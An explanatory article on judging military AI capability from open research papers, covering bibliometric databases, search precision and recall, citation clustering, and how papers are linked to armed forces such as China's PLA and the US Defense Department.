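# Reading military AI capability from open research papers

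## From a published paper to a working military system

Analysts who want to know how well an armed force can use artificial intelligence often start with research papers because the papers, unlike most of the weapons, are public. They gather a set of papers, called a corpus, on subjects such as satellite imagery, target recognition and self-driving vehicles. They count the papers by country and institution and read some of them closely. The counting is called bibliometrics, the measurement of research through papers, citations, authors and institutions. They want to assess military AI capability, meaning what an armed force can do with AI in operations, which may be much more or much less than its researchers have shown in a laboratory.

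A country's share of research papers can differ widely from its military capability. In remote sensing, the gathering of information about objects or terrain from a distance, researchers in China wrote 47 percent of the world's journal papers in 2021–2023 and researchers in the United States wrote 9.29 percent, according to *Remote Sensing Publications 1961–2023* (Laefer and Hua, 2025). Defence analysts do not conclude from this five-to-one ratio that American military sensing is five times weaker than China's.

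Some analysts think a country can lead in research papers while trailing in the technology itself. Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024), in *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), put China ahead in research on detecting and tracking hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, but judge the United States to be more advanced in the technology. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies top 10 country snapshot* (2023) gives China 73.3 percent of the most cited work on the subject and the runner-up 14.1 percent. They give no measurement to support their view that the United States is ahead, so it counts as informed opinion. They explain that a country sometimes publishes heavily because it is behind and is spending to catch up, while researchers in the leading country may have moved their work into classified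 systems. Their counter-example is drones, where China leads in both papers and products and makes 90 percent of the commercial drones in use in the United States.

### Where the papers stop

A military AI system passes through several stages before anyone relies on it. The table shows these stages for an invented but typical case, a program that finds ships in radar images.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can usually see |
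|---|---|---|
| Published research | A university team trains the program on public images | The paper, sometimes the data and code |
| Restricted development | A defence laboratory or contractor retrains it on military images | Very little; perhaps a patent |
| Prototype | Engineers fit it to a real radar and an onboard computer | Patents, models at trade shows |
| Trial | Crews fly it against ships at sea | Announcements, seldom the results |
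| Purchase | The armed force orders it in quantity | Contract awards, budget lines |
| Fielding | Units receive it and train with it | Exercise footage, parades |
| Use in operations | Commanders act on what it reports | Combat footage, wreckage, inquiries |

Lead time is the number of years between a published result and a fielded system that depends on it. A system is fielded when military units have it for use, beyond prototypes and trials.

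The US Department of Defense grades the maturity of a technology on nine readiness levels. A version of the scale on the site of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, lists the evidence assessors should expect at each level. Published research takes a technology through levels 1 and 2, where someone has observed the basic principles and worked out a possible application. From level 3, assessors want test results, first from separate components in a laboratory, then from a prototype in realistic conditions (level 6), and then from a prototype in an operational environment such as an aircraft (level 7). At level 9, the system has worked on real missions. Papers on recognition software often reach level 3 or 4, because a test on stored images is a laboratory test, but they rarely go further. The scale does not measure quantity, so a level 9 technology may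 exist in a single copy.

Disclosure rules explain much of the break in the public record. American policy since the Reagan administration has kept fundamental research open. Under a Pentagon memo quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the products of that research are "to remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible", and classification is the only proper way to control them. Technical documents from later work carry a distribution statement. The statements listed in the *Guide to Marking Documents* (2023), from the Pentagon's technical archive, DTIC, range from A, which allows public release, to those that limit readers to government agencies and their contractors. A team may therefore continue the same project but stop publishing in journals because the work now falls under different rules.

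Most military research and development money goes to the later stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the three earliest categories of military research received $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 13 percent of the main research and development account. Upgrades to systems already in service or cleared for full production received $51.8 billion, or 37 percent. Published papers come mainly from work funded by the smaller sum and by civilian grants.

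Some military AI now skips the early stages because armed forces buy finished models, so their own researchers' papers don't show what they have acquired. The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) set out seven projects for fiscal year 2026 to speed up adoption, and in May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

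### Four technologies with two kinds of user

Remote sensing equipment ranges from handheld scanners to satellites. Guo's *Bibliometrics spatial-temporal evolution analysis of the development of remote sensing* lists food security, disaster assessment and national defence among its uses, and these can rely on the same techniques. For example, a hyperspectral camera records light in many narrow bands of wavelength, and each material has its own pattern across those bands. An agriculture ministry can use the patterns to tell wheat from maize, while an army can use them to tell a camouflage net from the trees around it. The same algorithm may sort the pixels in both cases.

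Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is radar on a moving platform that combines many echoes into one detailed image. An ordinary radar with an antenna of length D, observing at wavelength λ from distance R, cannot separate two objects along its line of flight if they are closer together than about λR/D. For a satellite 600 kilometres from the scene, with a five-metre antenna and a three-centimetre wavelength, that is 3.6 kilometres, too coarse to find a tank. A SAR satellite sends out pulses as it travels and stores each echo, and a computer then adds the echoes as if one antenna, kilometres long, had received them all. In the standard mode the resolution becomes about D/2, here 2.5 metres, at any distance. Radar works at night and through cloud, so an air force can watch an enemy airfield on an overcast night. A civil protection agency can map a flood in the same conditions, because calm water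 reflects the pulses away from the satellite and shows up dark. SAR images are grainy and hard to read by eye, so a paper on removing the grain helps both the air force and the agency.

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data. The classic form marks every patch of an image that might be an object, discards those with the wrong size or shape, and compares the rest with classes it has learned, such as tank, truck or missile launcher. Newer neural networks do all of this in one pass. One military use is in missile seekers. According to *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021), helping seekers recognise targets is the main application of AI for the Rocket Force, the missile branch of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Traffic planners use software of the same design,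 called object detection, to count cars in aerial photographs.

Autonomy is the ability of a vehicle or weapon to carry out tasks without step-by-step human control. The machine must sense its surroundings, work out where it is, choose a path and correct itself as it moves. A driverless supply vehicle crossing open country needs these abilities, and so does a farm robot. Murdick and colleagues describe 18 Chinese papers on robots and difficult terrain that a computer grouped together because they tended to cite one another. Ten came from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Another, from the civilian Tianjin University of Technology, proposed a way for a robot to classify the ground around it so that it can move better, and a reader who saw only that paper would have no reason to think of the army.

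### What a bibliographic record holds

Analysts usually begin with the records a database keeps for each paper rather than with the papers themselves. The records that Laefer and Hua downloaded had more than thirty fields, including the title, authors, affiliations, journal, abstract, subject terms, number of references and funders. Affiliations link a paper to a university, company or military academy, and analysts also use them to assign the paper a nationality. Schmid, in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, counts a paper as American if an author gives an American address, regardless of that author's citizenship.

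A paper's references are the earlier works it draws on, and its citations come from later papers that refer to it. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so analysts compare papers of the same age. A high-impact paper is usually defined as one among the 10 percent most cited in its field and year.

Publication records have gaps. Laefer and Hua found the publication year missing so often that they filled it in themselves, and they had no information on funders before 1981. Authors supply their own affiliations, and Murdick and colleagues did not check whether an author held a second post elsewhere. The records also don't show whether anyone later built what a paper describes.

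### Effort, priorities and capability

Suppose the number of Chinese papers on recognising ships in radar images doubles in three years. The rise might mean that China is doing more research on the subject, that its navy wants this capability, or that its navy now has it. Analysts often treat these three claims as one, but each needs its own evidence.

A paper count comes closest to measuring research effort, and budgets, grants and staff numbers would confirm a rise in that effort. Laefer and Hua report that Chinese funders appear in 53.8 percent of the remote-sensing papers from 2021–2023 and American funders in 5 percent. Both shares come from acknowledgements in the same papers, so they are not an independent check. Even a confirmed rise in effort supports only a modest conclusion. Laefer speaks of a shift in "global technological leadership" in her university's announcement of the study,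 NYU Tandon's *China Commands 47% of Remote Sensing Research, While U.S. Produces Just 9%*, but her data show who publishes. Establishing technological leadership would require evidence about what the technology does.

Papers by military authors are better evidence of what the armed forces want than national totals are, and the best confirmation is money that the armed forces commit separately. Useful sources include procurement notices (published requests for goods or research and announcements of who won the contract), doctrine and prize contests. Murdick and colleagues counted about fourteen times as many papers on computer vision as on language processing among the AI work of China's military and police in 2010–2019. In 2020 the Rocket Force put $1.1 million into a contest for university teams on image recognition and remote sensing in cluttered scenes. These findings agree, so a strong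 interest in machine vision is quite believable. The low count for language processing predates large language models, so it is weak evidence of what the PLA wants today. A small number of papers also doesn't prove a lack of interest, because armed forces tend to keep quiet about specific applications. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov took the absence of nuclear fission papers from American journals as a sign of a bomb project.

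Evidence of a military capability comes from trial results, deliveries to units, and performance in exercises or war. It is easy to claim capability too early. Murdick and colleagues write that the Rocket Force's research on autonomous flight had already "paid dividends", and cite the CH-901, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it) that a Chinese state company unveiled in 2018. The research and the weapon involve the same subject, but they name no contract, patent or shared researcher that connects the two. The unveiling also doesn't show that the weapon was fielded. A contract linking them would be good evidence that the research reached a product, and delivery records and test results would be evidence of capability.

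### Who uses the method, and what they claim for it

Three research organisations have done much of the public work, and all of them claim less than the headlines about their numbers suggest. ASPI tracks high-impact papers in 74 technologies. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), an article in the institute's journal, *The Strategist*, reports that China leads in 69 of them and that the tracker measures how intensively a country researches a technology, "not a country's current level" in it. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) presents its measure of how far one country dominates a field as a leading indicator of possible future dominance, including in military capability. Wong Leung and colleagues concede that manufacturing and policy also affect whether that forecast comes true.

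Murdick and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treat the PLA's open research as a useful signal of the Chinese military's priorities. They describe the PLA's research as an unknown mix of open and undisclosed projects, and they do not try to judge the quality of the papers.

Schmid's method for RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, ranks countries in a chosen field of science. It keeps four measures separate, including high-impact papers and patents, because a single combined score could hide a country's weak points. Schmid warns that the results may mislead in fields where much of the progress is secret, and suggests that analysts also count wind tunnels when assessing hypersonic weapons. The method measures a country's ability to advance a field and leaves out technology the country buys, steals or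 receives from an ally. Schmid thinks those routes matter a good deal for some weapons, and cites the spread of atomic bombs and rockets after the Second World War.

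## Collecting the right papers

An analyst who wants to count papers on recognising ships in radar images must choose a database, decide which languages and kinds of publication to include, and pick out the relevant papers from millions. These choices can decide which country appears to lead. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* counted highly cited papers from 2018–2022 and compared the results with ASPI's. ASPI had China ahead in machine learning and roughly level with the United States in language processing, while CSET had the United States ahead in both. The two teams used different databases and different methods for finding papers, crediting countries and ranking citations, so the comparison doesn't show which choice changed the result.

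### Databases

Web of Science and Scopus, two subscription services, cover mainly established journals. *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) cites earlier comparisons which found that Scopus covers more journals than Web of Science and that both over-represent English, the natural sciences and engineering. The bias toward English is a serious problem for military subjects because it leaves out many Chinese papers, while the bias toward engineering does little harm. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), Ish, Lohn and Curriden searched Scopus for "machine learning" and found 4,365 papers from Chinese institutions. Searching for the same term in Chinese returned 10,733 papers in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language journals.

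OpenAlex, which opened in 2022, is free and includes more conference papers, preprints and non-English work. It took most of its early records from Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft closed in 2021. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAlex with Peking University Library's list of 1,987 core Chinese-language journals. OpenAlex included 734 of the journals (37 percent), but only 24 percent of the articles in those 734. In aerospace and aviation, it included 6 of 25 journals and about a third of the articles in those six. More than 94 percent of the Chinese articles came from the Microsoft records, so coverage is thin for the recent years that interest analysts most.

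Gaps like these can look like real changes in publishing. In OpenAlex, Chinese output climbs until it matches American output in 2011, then drops steeply to a low in 2016, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sign of growing secrecy. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found no such drop in Web of Science or Scopus. They first suspected that OpenAlex had assigned foreign institutions to China, but the 50 institutions they checked by hand were all Chinese. The cause was the Chinese database CNKI, which supplied 60–70 percent of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011 but almost none by 2016. When the team removed the CNKI records, the rise and fall disappeared.

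Restricting the search to English would not have helped, because OpenAlex had labelled the CNKI papers as English based on their translated titles and abstracts. Zheng and colleagues read a sample of these papers and found that 99 percent were in Chinese.

The choice between journals and conferences also matters, because AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) collected 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. American institutions appeared on 45 percent of them and Chinese institutions on 25 percent. Among AI papers from publications of all kinds, found using the team's best method, the United States had 14 percent and China 38 percent. The conferences are a reasonable place to see who is developing new general methods, but none of the 13 specialises in radar, remote sensing or robotics, so an analyst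 interested in military sensing needs the journals too.

### Keywords, classifiers and their errors

The simplest way to find papers on a subject is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. Analysts judge such a search by its precision, the share of returned papers that are relevant, and its recall, the share of all relevant papers that the search returned.

Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers on finding ships in radar images with neural networks in 2018, and another 1,000 in 2022. One analyst searches for papers that mention ships, radar and "neural network". Another runs the same search but accepts either "neural network" or "deep learning". Authors use "deep learning" more often in 2022 than in 2018.

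| Search terms | Year | Papers returned | Relevant papers among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "neural network" | 2018 | 800 | 600 | 75% | 60% |
| "neural network" | 2022 | 600 | 400 | 67% | 40% |
| either term | 2018 | 850 | 650 | 76% | 65% |
| either term | 2022 | 1,200 | 900 | 75% | 90% |

The first analyst reports a fall of 25 percent and the second a rise of 41 percent, although only the wording of the papers has changed. Both could correct their counts by multiplying them by precision and dividing by recall, which gives 1,000 in every row. They would need to measure both rates separately for each year, and for each country to compare countries. Precision is easy to measure, since the analyst only has to read a sample of the results. Recall is harder because it depends on papers the search missed, so analysts usually test a search on a collection of papers whose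 subjects they already know.

Schoeberl and colleagues ran such a test on the preprint server arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and editors correct the tags. A search with keywords that CSET had refined over two years reached 79 percent precision and 62 percent recall. A trained classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which titles and abstracts belong to a subject, reached 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall. The keyword search found only half of the conference papers, while the classifier found 81 percent, though the classifier had an advantage because its training data included many of them.

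The classifier works only on English text, so the team recommends keywords for Chinese. Comparisons between countries therefore rely on two methods with different error rates, and the team did not measure the rate for the Chinese keywords. CSET's lists contain 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones. "Autonomous vehicle" and "autonomous navigation" are on the English list but have no Chinese counterpart, and neither list includes "target recognition" or "radar". A Chinese-language paper on steering a drone is included only if it also uses a listed term, such as "neural network", or has an English abstract that matches.

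The choice of method affects the main results. Schoeberl and colleagues applied keywords, the classifier and two other methods to the same 72 million publications. Five million papers counted as AI research under at least one method, but only about 595,000 did under all four. China's share ranged from 35 to 44 percent, while the American share stayed at 13 or 14 percent.

Keyword searches can also distort the picture of what armed forces do with AI. For *Military Applications of Machine Learning*, Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre (2022) searched Web of Science for papers up to 2021 containing both "machine learning" and "military", and kept 525. They grouped the papers' keywords into five themes, three of which were psychological disorders, data about soldiers (including their risk of suicide) and military medicine. A reader might conclude that armed forces use machine learning mainly to look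 after their own people.

The subject categories of the same 525 papers suggest otherwise. Electrical engineering covers 31 percent, artificial intelligence 23 percent and psychiatry under 4 percent. The search word is the likely explanation. A psychiatrist writes "military" because it describes the patients, while an engineer detecting warships in images can write "ship" or "target" instead. Galán and colleagues suggest another reason, that governments probably place fewer strategic restrictions on medical research. Both effects would make the search a poor guide to weapons research.

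### Clusters of papers that cite one another

Analysts can use citations to find related papers without guessing the right search terms. Software links each paper to the papers it cites, then divides the network into clusters whose members cite one another more than they cite outside papers. A paper's references can place it in the right cluster even if it is in Chinese with no English abstract, or uses unfamiliar vocabulary.

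*Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) examines the Pentagon's own research. Probasco and Schoeberl started from papers by authors at Defense Department institutions because they reasoned that keywords would lead them back to what they already knew. Of 85,643 clusters of papers, 34,387 contained at least one paper from these institutions. They narrowed these to 17 fast-growing AI clusters that were being cited in other fields, and showed them to six experts on military AI. A cluster on detecting forged images surprised the experts, most of whom did not know of it. They also saw a connection between several clusters on robot navigation.

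The experts learned little from the automatically extracted phrases describing each cluster until they read some of the titles and abstracts. Large language models were missing from the list, partly because a cluster can't form around a new subject until papers on it have been published and cited.

Someone must also decide what share of a cluster's papers must concern AI for it to count as an AI cluster. According to CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science*, 59 percent of clusters in which 10 to 25 percent of the papers concern AI belong to computer science. That rises to 82 percent for clusters in the 25 to 50 percent band and 99 percent for those above 75 percent. A high threshold therefore excludes most of the clusters where engineers and doctors apply AI to their own problems. The Map of Science, a public tool from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), now uses 10 percent,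 according to ETO's *Documentation*. A low threshold seems better for military subjects, since a paper that applies a neural network to radar may be grouped with radar papers that use no AI.

### CSET's count of papers by China's security forces

The 2021 study by Murdick and colleagues combined these methods. They searched CNKI's journals and three international databases for papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author from the PLA, the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) or the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They found 597,753 papers in Chinese venues, 83 percent of the total, and 118,131 elsewhere.

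The imbalance was greater for AI research, with 51,602 papers (93 percent) only in CNKI and 3,734 in other, mostly English-language venues. Between 2017 and 2019 the security forces' AI papers increased by about 18 percent a year, while their papers on all subjects fell by about 3 percent a year. Part of that fall may come from delays in recording papers, because the world total in the same databases also fell by just under 2 percent a year. CSET compiled its keywords in 2019 and 2020, so they may catch recent AI papers better than old ones, but vocabulary probably didn't change enough in two years to explain the growth in AI papers.

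A paper counted as AI if a single keyword appeared anywhere in its title, abstract or full text, according to a later supplement from CSET. This broad definition helps to explain why 12 percent of the AI papers had authors at hospitals or other medical organisations. To narrow the set, Murdick and colleagues took 49,105 of the CNKI papers, which fell into 14,238 clusters. They kept a cluster if at least 25 percent of its papers contained Chinese AI keywords or if a trained classifier marked at least 25 percent of them as AI. This left 13,093 papers, about a quarter of those they started with.

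Computer vision was the largest named subfield, with 5,503 of these papers, compared with 546 for robotics and 383 for language processing. A mixed category of general AI had 6,661. It included targeting, multi-target tracking and path planning for vehicles, so the computer vision total leaves out much of the work closest to weapons.

The clusters give a more specific picture of each service's interests:

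- The air force was most active in a cluster on evidence theory, a mathematical way of combining uncertain reports, for example from several sensors that disagree about what an object is. Its researchers wrote 106 papers there, many on target recognition, and 56 of the 106 had co-authors at universities with close ties to the defence industry.
- The navy contributed 23 of the security forces' 206 papers in a cluster on radar signals. The three navy titles that the study quotes concern recognising how a radio signal carries its information, a step toward identifying an unknown transmitter.
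- The Rocket Force's two largest clusters dealt with steering missiles by the stars and with telling real warheads from other objects in the cloud around an incoming missile. In a further cluster, on autonomous missile navigation, it wrote 25 of 123 papers.

Murdick and colleagues did not assess the papers' quality, so a weak student exercise counts as much as an important result. The list also depends on their keywords and 25 percent rule, and a different threshold would have produced different clusters.

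### What a search in English misses

An analyst using only English-language databases would have seen 3,734 of the security forces' 55,336 AI papers. The range of subjects would have looked much more complete, because all but one of the 1,690 AI clusters that contained the forces' CNKI papers also contained papers they had published in English. However, an English corpus would probably exaggerate the forces' interest in language processing, since adding the English papers raised the number of language-processing clusters from 97 to 186 but the number of computer vision clusters only from 533 to 702.

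The loss also varies by institution. CSET's supplement, which runs to 2020, found no AI papers outside CNKI from the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, or from the department that develops the PLA's equipment. Their Chinese-language totals were low too, perhaps because staff publish under other affiliations or keep their work classified. By contrast, the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities that do a lot of military research, published 3,802 AI papers outside CNKI and 3,781 in it in 2018. A search in English therefore covers the universities fairly well but misses some military organisations entirely, which makes Chinese military AI research look more academic than it is.

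This gap in coverage has grown since 2021. ETO's *Documentation* for CSET's merged corpus, the collection behind the Map of Science, lists five sources, and CNKI is no longer one of them. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute the gap to restrictions on the use of Chinese-language datasets. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), a public chart that draws on CSET's data, covers only papers with an English title or abstract. Updating the 2021 study therefore requires separate access to CNKI. Without it, a newer count can't show whether the security forces' output has risen or fallen.

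### Sorting papers with language models

Large language models now do some of the sorting that once required long keyword lists or thousands of labelled examples. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on developing language models and on designing and making computer chips. The model was first prompted to summarise a paper's title and abstract in one sentence covering its motivation, problem and methods. It was then prompted to decide from that summary whether the paper belonged to either subject.

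They labelled a small set of papers by hand while writing the prompts, then labelled a larger random sample to measure the model's errors. For chips, precision was 86 percent and recall 73 percent, so the model missed about a quarter of the relevant papers. For language models, precision was 88 percent and recall 100 percent. Papers on language models make up a tiny part of the corpus, so the perfect recall may be based on only a handful of cases.

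Disagreement between human labellers limits how well a classifier can be checked. When ETO built a classifier for AI safety research, its staff labelled 2,806 papers. Other researchers relabelled 256 of them and agreed with the staff on 75 percent. The classifier had 73 percent precision and 80 percent recall, and some of its apparent errors are probably papers that people would also disagree on. "Military" is at least as hard to define, because many of the techniques also have civilian uses.

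An analyst sorting Chinese papers on target recognition would need a written definition of the topic, two people who read Chinese to label a sample, and separate error rates for early and late years. The published tests are of little help with Chinese text because Aiken and colleagues classified only English-language papers.

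## Tying papers to armed forces

An analyst who has collected papers on finding ships in radar images must then decide which are military. The usual evidence is who wrote a paper, who paid for it and who else worked on it, and these can conflict. *Picking flowers, making honey*, Joske's (2018) report for ASPI on the PLA's work with foreign universities, mentions a paper by scientists at the University of Manchester and a visiting student from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). The paper lists grants from the US Air Force and Navy. An analyst could classify it as British civilian, Chinese military or American military research, depending on which evidence they used.

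### Three tests of a military link

Under the affiliation test, a paper counts as military if at least one author lists a military employer, such as a naval laboratory or an army academy. Murdick and colleagues used this test for China's security forces. They left out research that the forces only funded, because they regarded a direct affiliation as the clearest public sign of what an organisation works on. The link is hard to dispute, since a military employee worked on the paper. But the test misses civilians working under contract and anyone who lists a different employer. It can also lead analysts to treat everything a military employee writes as weapons research, although armed forces employ many doctors.

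Under the funder test, a paper is military if an armed force helped to fund it, which analysts learn from the acknowledgements. This test includes work from civilian universities, but it can miss military-funded papers because authors report their funders unevenly. Probasco and Toney (2024), in *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, a CSET study, note that the grant data in OpenAlex is "fairly limited". A military grant also doesn't mean that the armed force has ordered equipment. For example, two 2025 papers on neural mechanisms had funding from both the US Air Force's basic research office and the National Institutes of Health.

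Under the co-author test, a paper has a military link if one of its authors works at an institution close to an armed force, even if that institution is formally civilian. Analysts use the test mainly to trace how knowledge might pass from one country to another. It misses knowledge that scientists share through visits and supervision, and it can lead analysts to attribute one author's connections to the whole paper. Probasco and Toney looked at papers that Pentagon researchers wrote with colleagues at Chinese defence universities. Some were about cancer therapies, the solar wind or protecting the Earth from asteroids, and a handful had dozens of authors from several countries.

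The co-author test also depends on a list of suspect institutions. For China, that list can be short or very long.

### How Chinese universities take part in military research

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian universities and firms into military development. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), a report that introduced an ASPI database of Chinese institutions and their military ties, traces the policy to President Hu Jintao in 2007. Xi Jinping later made it a national strategy. The Chinese agency that protects classified work at universities describes a division of labour in which universities do the most exploratory research, defence institutes solve particular technical problems and develop key components, and state-owned defence companies run the large projects and produce the equipment. If the system works as described, university papers mostly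 show its earliest stage.

The link to the military is clearest for papers from the PLA's own institutions, such as the National University of Defense Technology, the Academy of Military Sciences and the Rocket Force Engineering University. Joske listed 52 such institutions in 2019.

The Seven Sons of National Defence are formally civilian universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They are Beihang University (also called the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics), the Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

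The seven universities spend about half of their research money on defence. In 2018 Harbin Institute of Technology spent 1.97 billion yuan on defence research, which was 52 percent of its research budget and not far below what the Australian government spent on defence science. Just under 30 percent of the seven universities' employed graduates, more than 10,000 people a year, go into the defence sector. Joske thinks it is more accurate to call them "defence universities" than civilian ones.

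Other universities usually acquire military work in stages. The defence industry agency, SASTIND, first signs an agreement with the ministry or province that runs a university to develop the university jointly. SASTIND then approves particular subjects there, such as armament technology, as defence disciplines. One university expected about 7 million yuan to build up each discipline. A university with established defence disciplines is better placed to apply for a defence laboratory. It also needs a security credential to join classified projects, and many PLA tenders require one. The credential comes in three grades.

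By 2019 Joske had found 101 such agreements covering 61 universities, and more than half of the agreements were less than five years old. He also found more than 160 defence laboratories in civilian universities. Thirty-nine of these were of the most prestigious type, which the PLA and SASTIND jointly supervise. More than 150 universities held security credentials, but he could identify only eight with the top-secret grade.

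The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, is outside the seven but has close defence ties. It has at least seven defence laboratories, and CETC, a state-owned maker of military electronics, helps supervise it. In 2017, 16.4 percent of its employed graduates worked in the defence sector. ASPI has since expanded its database and reports closer ties between dozens of leading universities and state arms manufacturers, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*.

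The Chinese Academy of Sciences is harder to classify. It is the state's largest civilian research organisation, with institutes in most branches of science, and some of them do military work. Its Institute of Automation, for example, built a wargaming platform. The Pentagon's Section 1286 list, required by the defence act for 2019, names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk to US-funded research. In June 2025 the Pentagon added several of the academy's institutes, including its Institute of Physics, as UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) shows. In July 2026 it added the academy itself, according to a notice to researchers at the University of Illinois. An analyst who used the newer entry to classify papers would count even the academy's botany papers as linked to the military.

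### Cover names and changed names

An affiliation may not reveal a military tie if the author disguises their employer. Joske's 2018 report found that most PLA scientists abroad seemed open about where they worked, but it identified two dozen new cases of scientists travelling under cover. Some listed an institute that existed in name only.

The most productive of these was the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, with more than 1,300 publications. Joske checked a sample of its authors and traced nearly all of them to the PLA Information Engineering University, which trains signals intelligence officers. One Chinese-language paper lists an author's employer as the PLA university in the Chinese text and as the Zhengzhou institute in the English abstract.

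Another cover name, the Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping, matters more to analysts of remote sensing. It was a real military institute until the PLA Information Engineering University absorbed it in 1999. Authors using its name have published nearly 300 papers. At a 2015 conference on mobile mapping in Australia, nine of the 40 Chinese military scientists on the programme listed the defunct institute as their employer, while others from the same university listed the university. Joske could not tell whether scientists chose the name themselves or whether it reflected how sensitive their work was, so a cover name is poor evidence that a paper is important.

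A cover name can also mislead a government that funds research. In January 2015 Norway expelled a Chinese researcher, Hu Xiaoxiang, and his supervisor at the University of Agder because the authorities believed Hu's work could help develop hypersonic cruise missiles. Hu had written five papers at Agder as a member of the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology". Joske identified this as a cover name for the Rocket Force Engineering University, where a missile research centre listed Hu as a prizewinner for his thesis on hypersonic aircraft. A Norwegian government grant for offshore wind energy had supported the work. An analyst using only the English affiliation and the funder would have classed all five papers as civilian.

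A court overturned the expulsions that September. Hu's lawyer said there was no evidence that his client had taken part in missile research with China. The government later won its appeal in the supervisor's case, but Joske could not establish whether it had appealed in Hu's.

Many defence laboratories at Chinese universities leave the word "defence" out of their English names and use "national key laboratory" or "fundamental science" laboratory. Those under the education ministry often appear as a "Ministry of Education Laboratory (B-category)", where only the letter B indicates defence work.

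Reorganisations cause similar errors without any intent to deceive. In 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force and made its space, cyber and information units separate forces under the Central Military Commission, the PLA's highest command. The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) suggests that a simpler chain of responsibility and concern about corruption were among the reasons. An analyst still searching for the old name would see the number of papers fall toward zero and might mistake this for secrecy.

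The way to handle changing names is to keep a table of every name an organisation has used, in Chinese and English, with dates. Murdick and colleagues put the PLA's former General Armaments Department and its successor, the Equipment Development Department, under one heading. The Pentagon's list similarly gives three alternative names for the China Coast Guard Academy. Cover names need more work, because someone has to compare the two versions of a paper or trace the authors one by one.

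### How the definition changes China's total

CSET's count of military AI papers depends heavily on which institutions an analyst includes. Murdick and colleagues report that the security forces' AI papers grew by 1,116, or 18 percent, a year in 2017–2019, which implies an annual total of a little over 6,000 by then. CSET's later supplement lists 7,583 AI papers from the Seven Sons in 2018 alone. Adding them would roughly double the yearly count, minus the papers the two groups wrote together.

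The effect is much larger in English-language sources. Outside CNKI, the Seven Sons published about as many AI papers in 2018 alone as the security forces did from 2010 to 2019. An analyst working in English who counts these seven universities as military would report about ten times as many papers a year.

The wider total probably includes many civilian papers. Harbin Institute of Technology spends 52 percent of its research budget on defence, but its civilian work probably produces most of its papers, since defence projects face tighter limits on publication. Leaving out the seven universities, though, would miss a good deal of the work that the PLA relies on. It is better to publish both totals and to check each university's papers for affiliations with defence laboratories.

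Lists of institutions have the same problem. The 2019 version of ASPI's tracker covered 159 organisations and placed 92 of them in its "very high risk" category. Of those 92, 52 belonged to the PLA and 20 were civilian universities.

### What an affiliation count finds in the United States

For *A Quantitative Assessment*, Probasco and Toney searched OpenAlex for papers from 2000 to 2021 with an author at a Defense Department organisation. They counted the armed services' laboratories, military hospitals and academies as Defense Department organisations, along with non-profit research centres that work mainly for the department, some of them attached to universities. The search found 136,008 papers, less than 1 percent of the papers in OpenAlex that list an author.

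Institutions appeared under many spellings, so Probasco and Toney cleaned the 200 most frequent names by hand. Those names accounted for 100,158 papers, 31 percent of which had at least one co-author from outside the department. Academics appeared on 83 percent of these joint papers, and employees of private companies on only 9 percent. The air force published the most papers, followed by military health institutions. Probasco and Toney suggest that the health institutions rank high because medical research is less sensitive than weapons research and doctors at teaching hospitals have strong reasons to publish.

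Most of the papers probably come from basic and applied research, the two earliest stages in the Pentagon's budget, because the results of later work are often classified. The American policy of keeping fundamental research open dates to a 1985 presidential directive, National Security Decision Directive 189, which defines such research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A 2010 Pentagon memo applies the principle to applied research too, except for rare projects likely to reveal how military systems perform, which is what an analyst of military capability would most like to know.

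The directive leaves much Pentagon-funded research open, but counting papers by affiliation misses most of it. The department gives more than half of its basic research budget to academic institutions. A professor with a navy grant normally lists a university address, so the paper fails the affiliation test, though it passes the funder test if the professor acknowledges the grant. Probasco and Toney counted only papers with an author from the department or its research centres, and warn that these reflect a small portion of its research.

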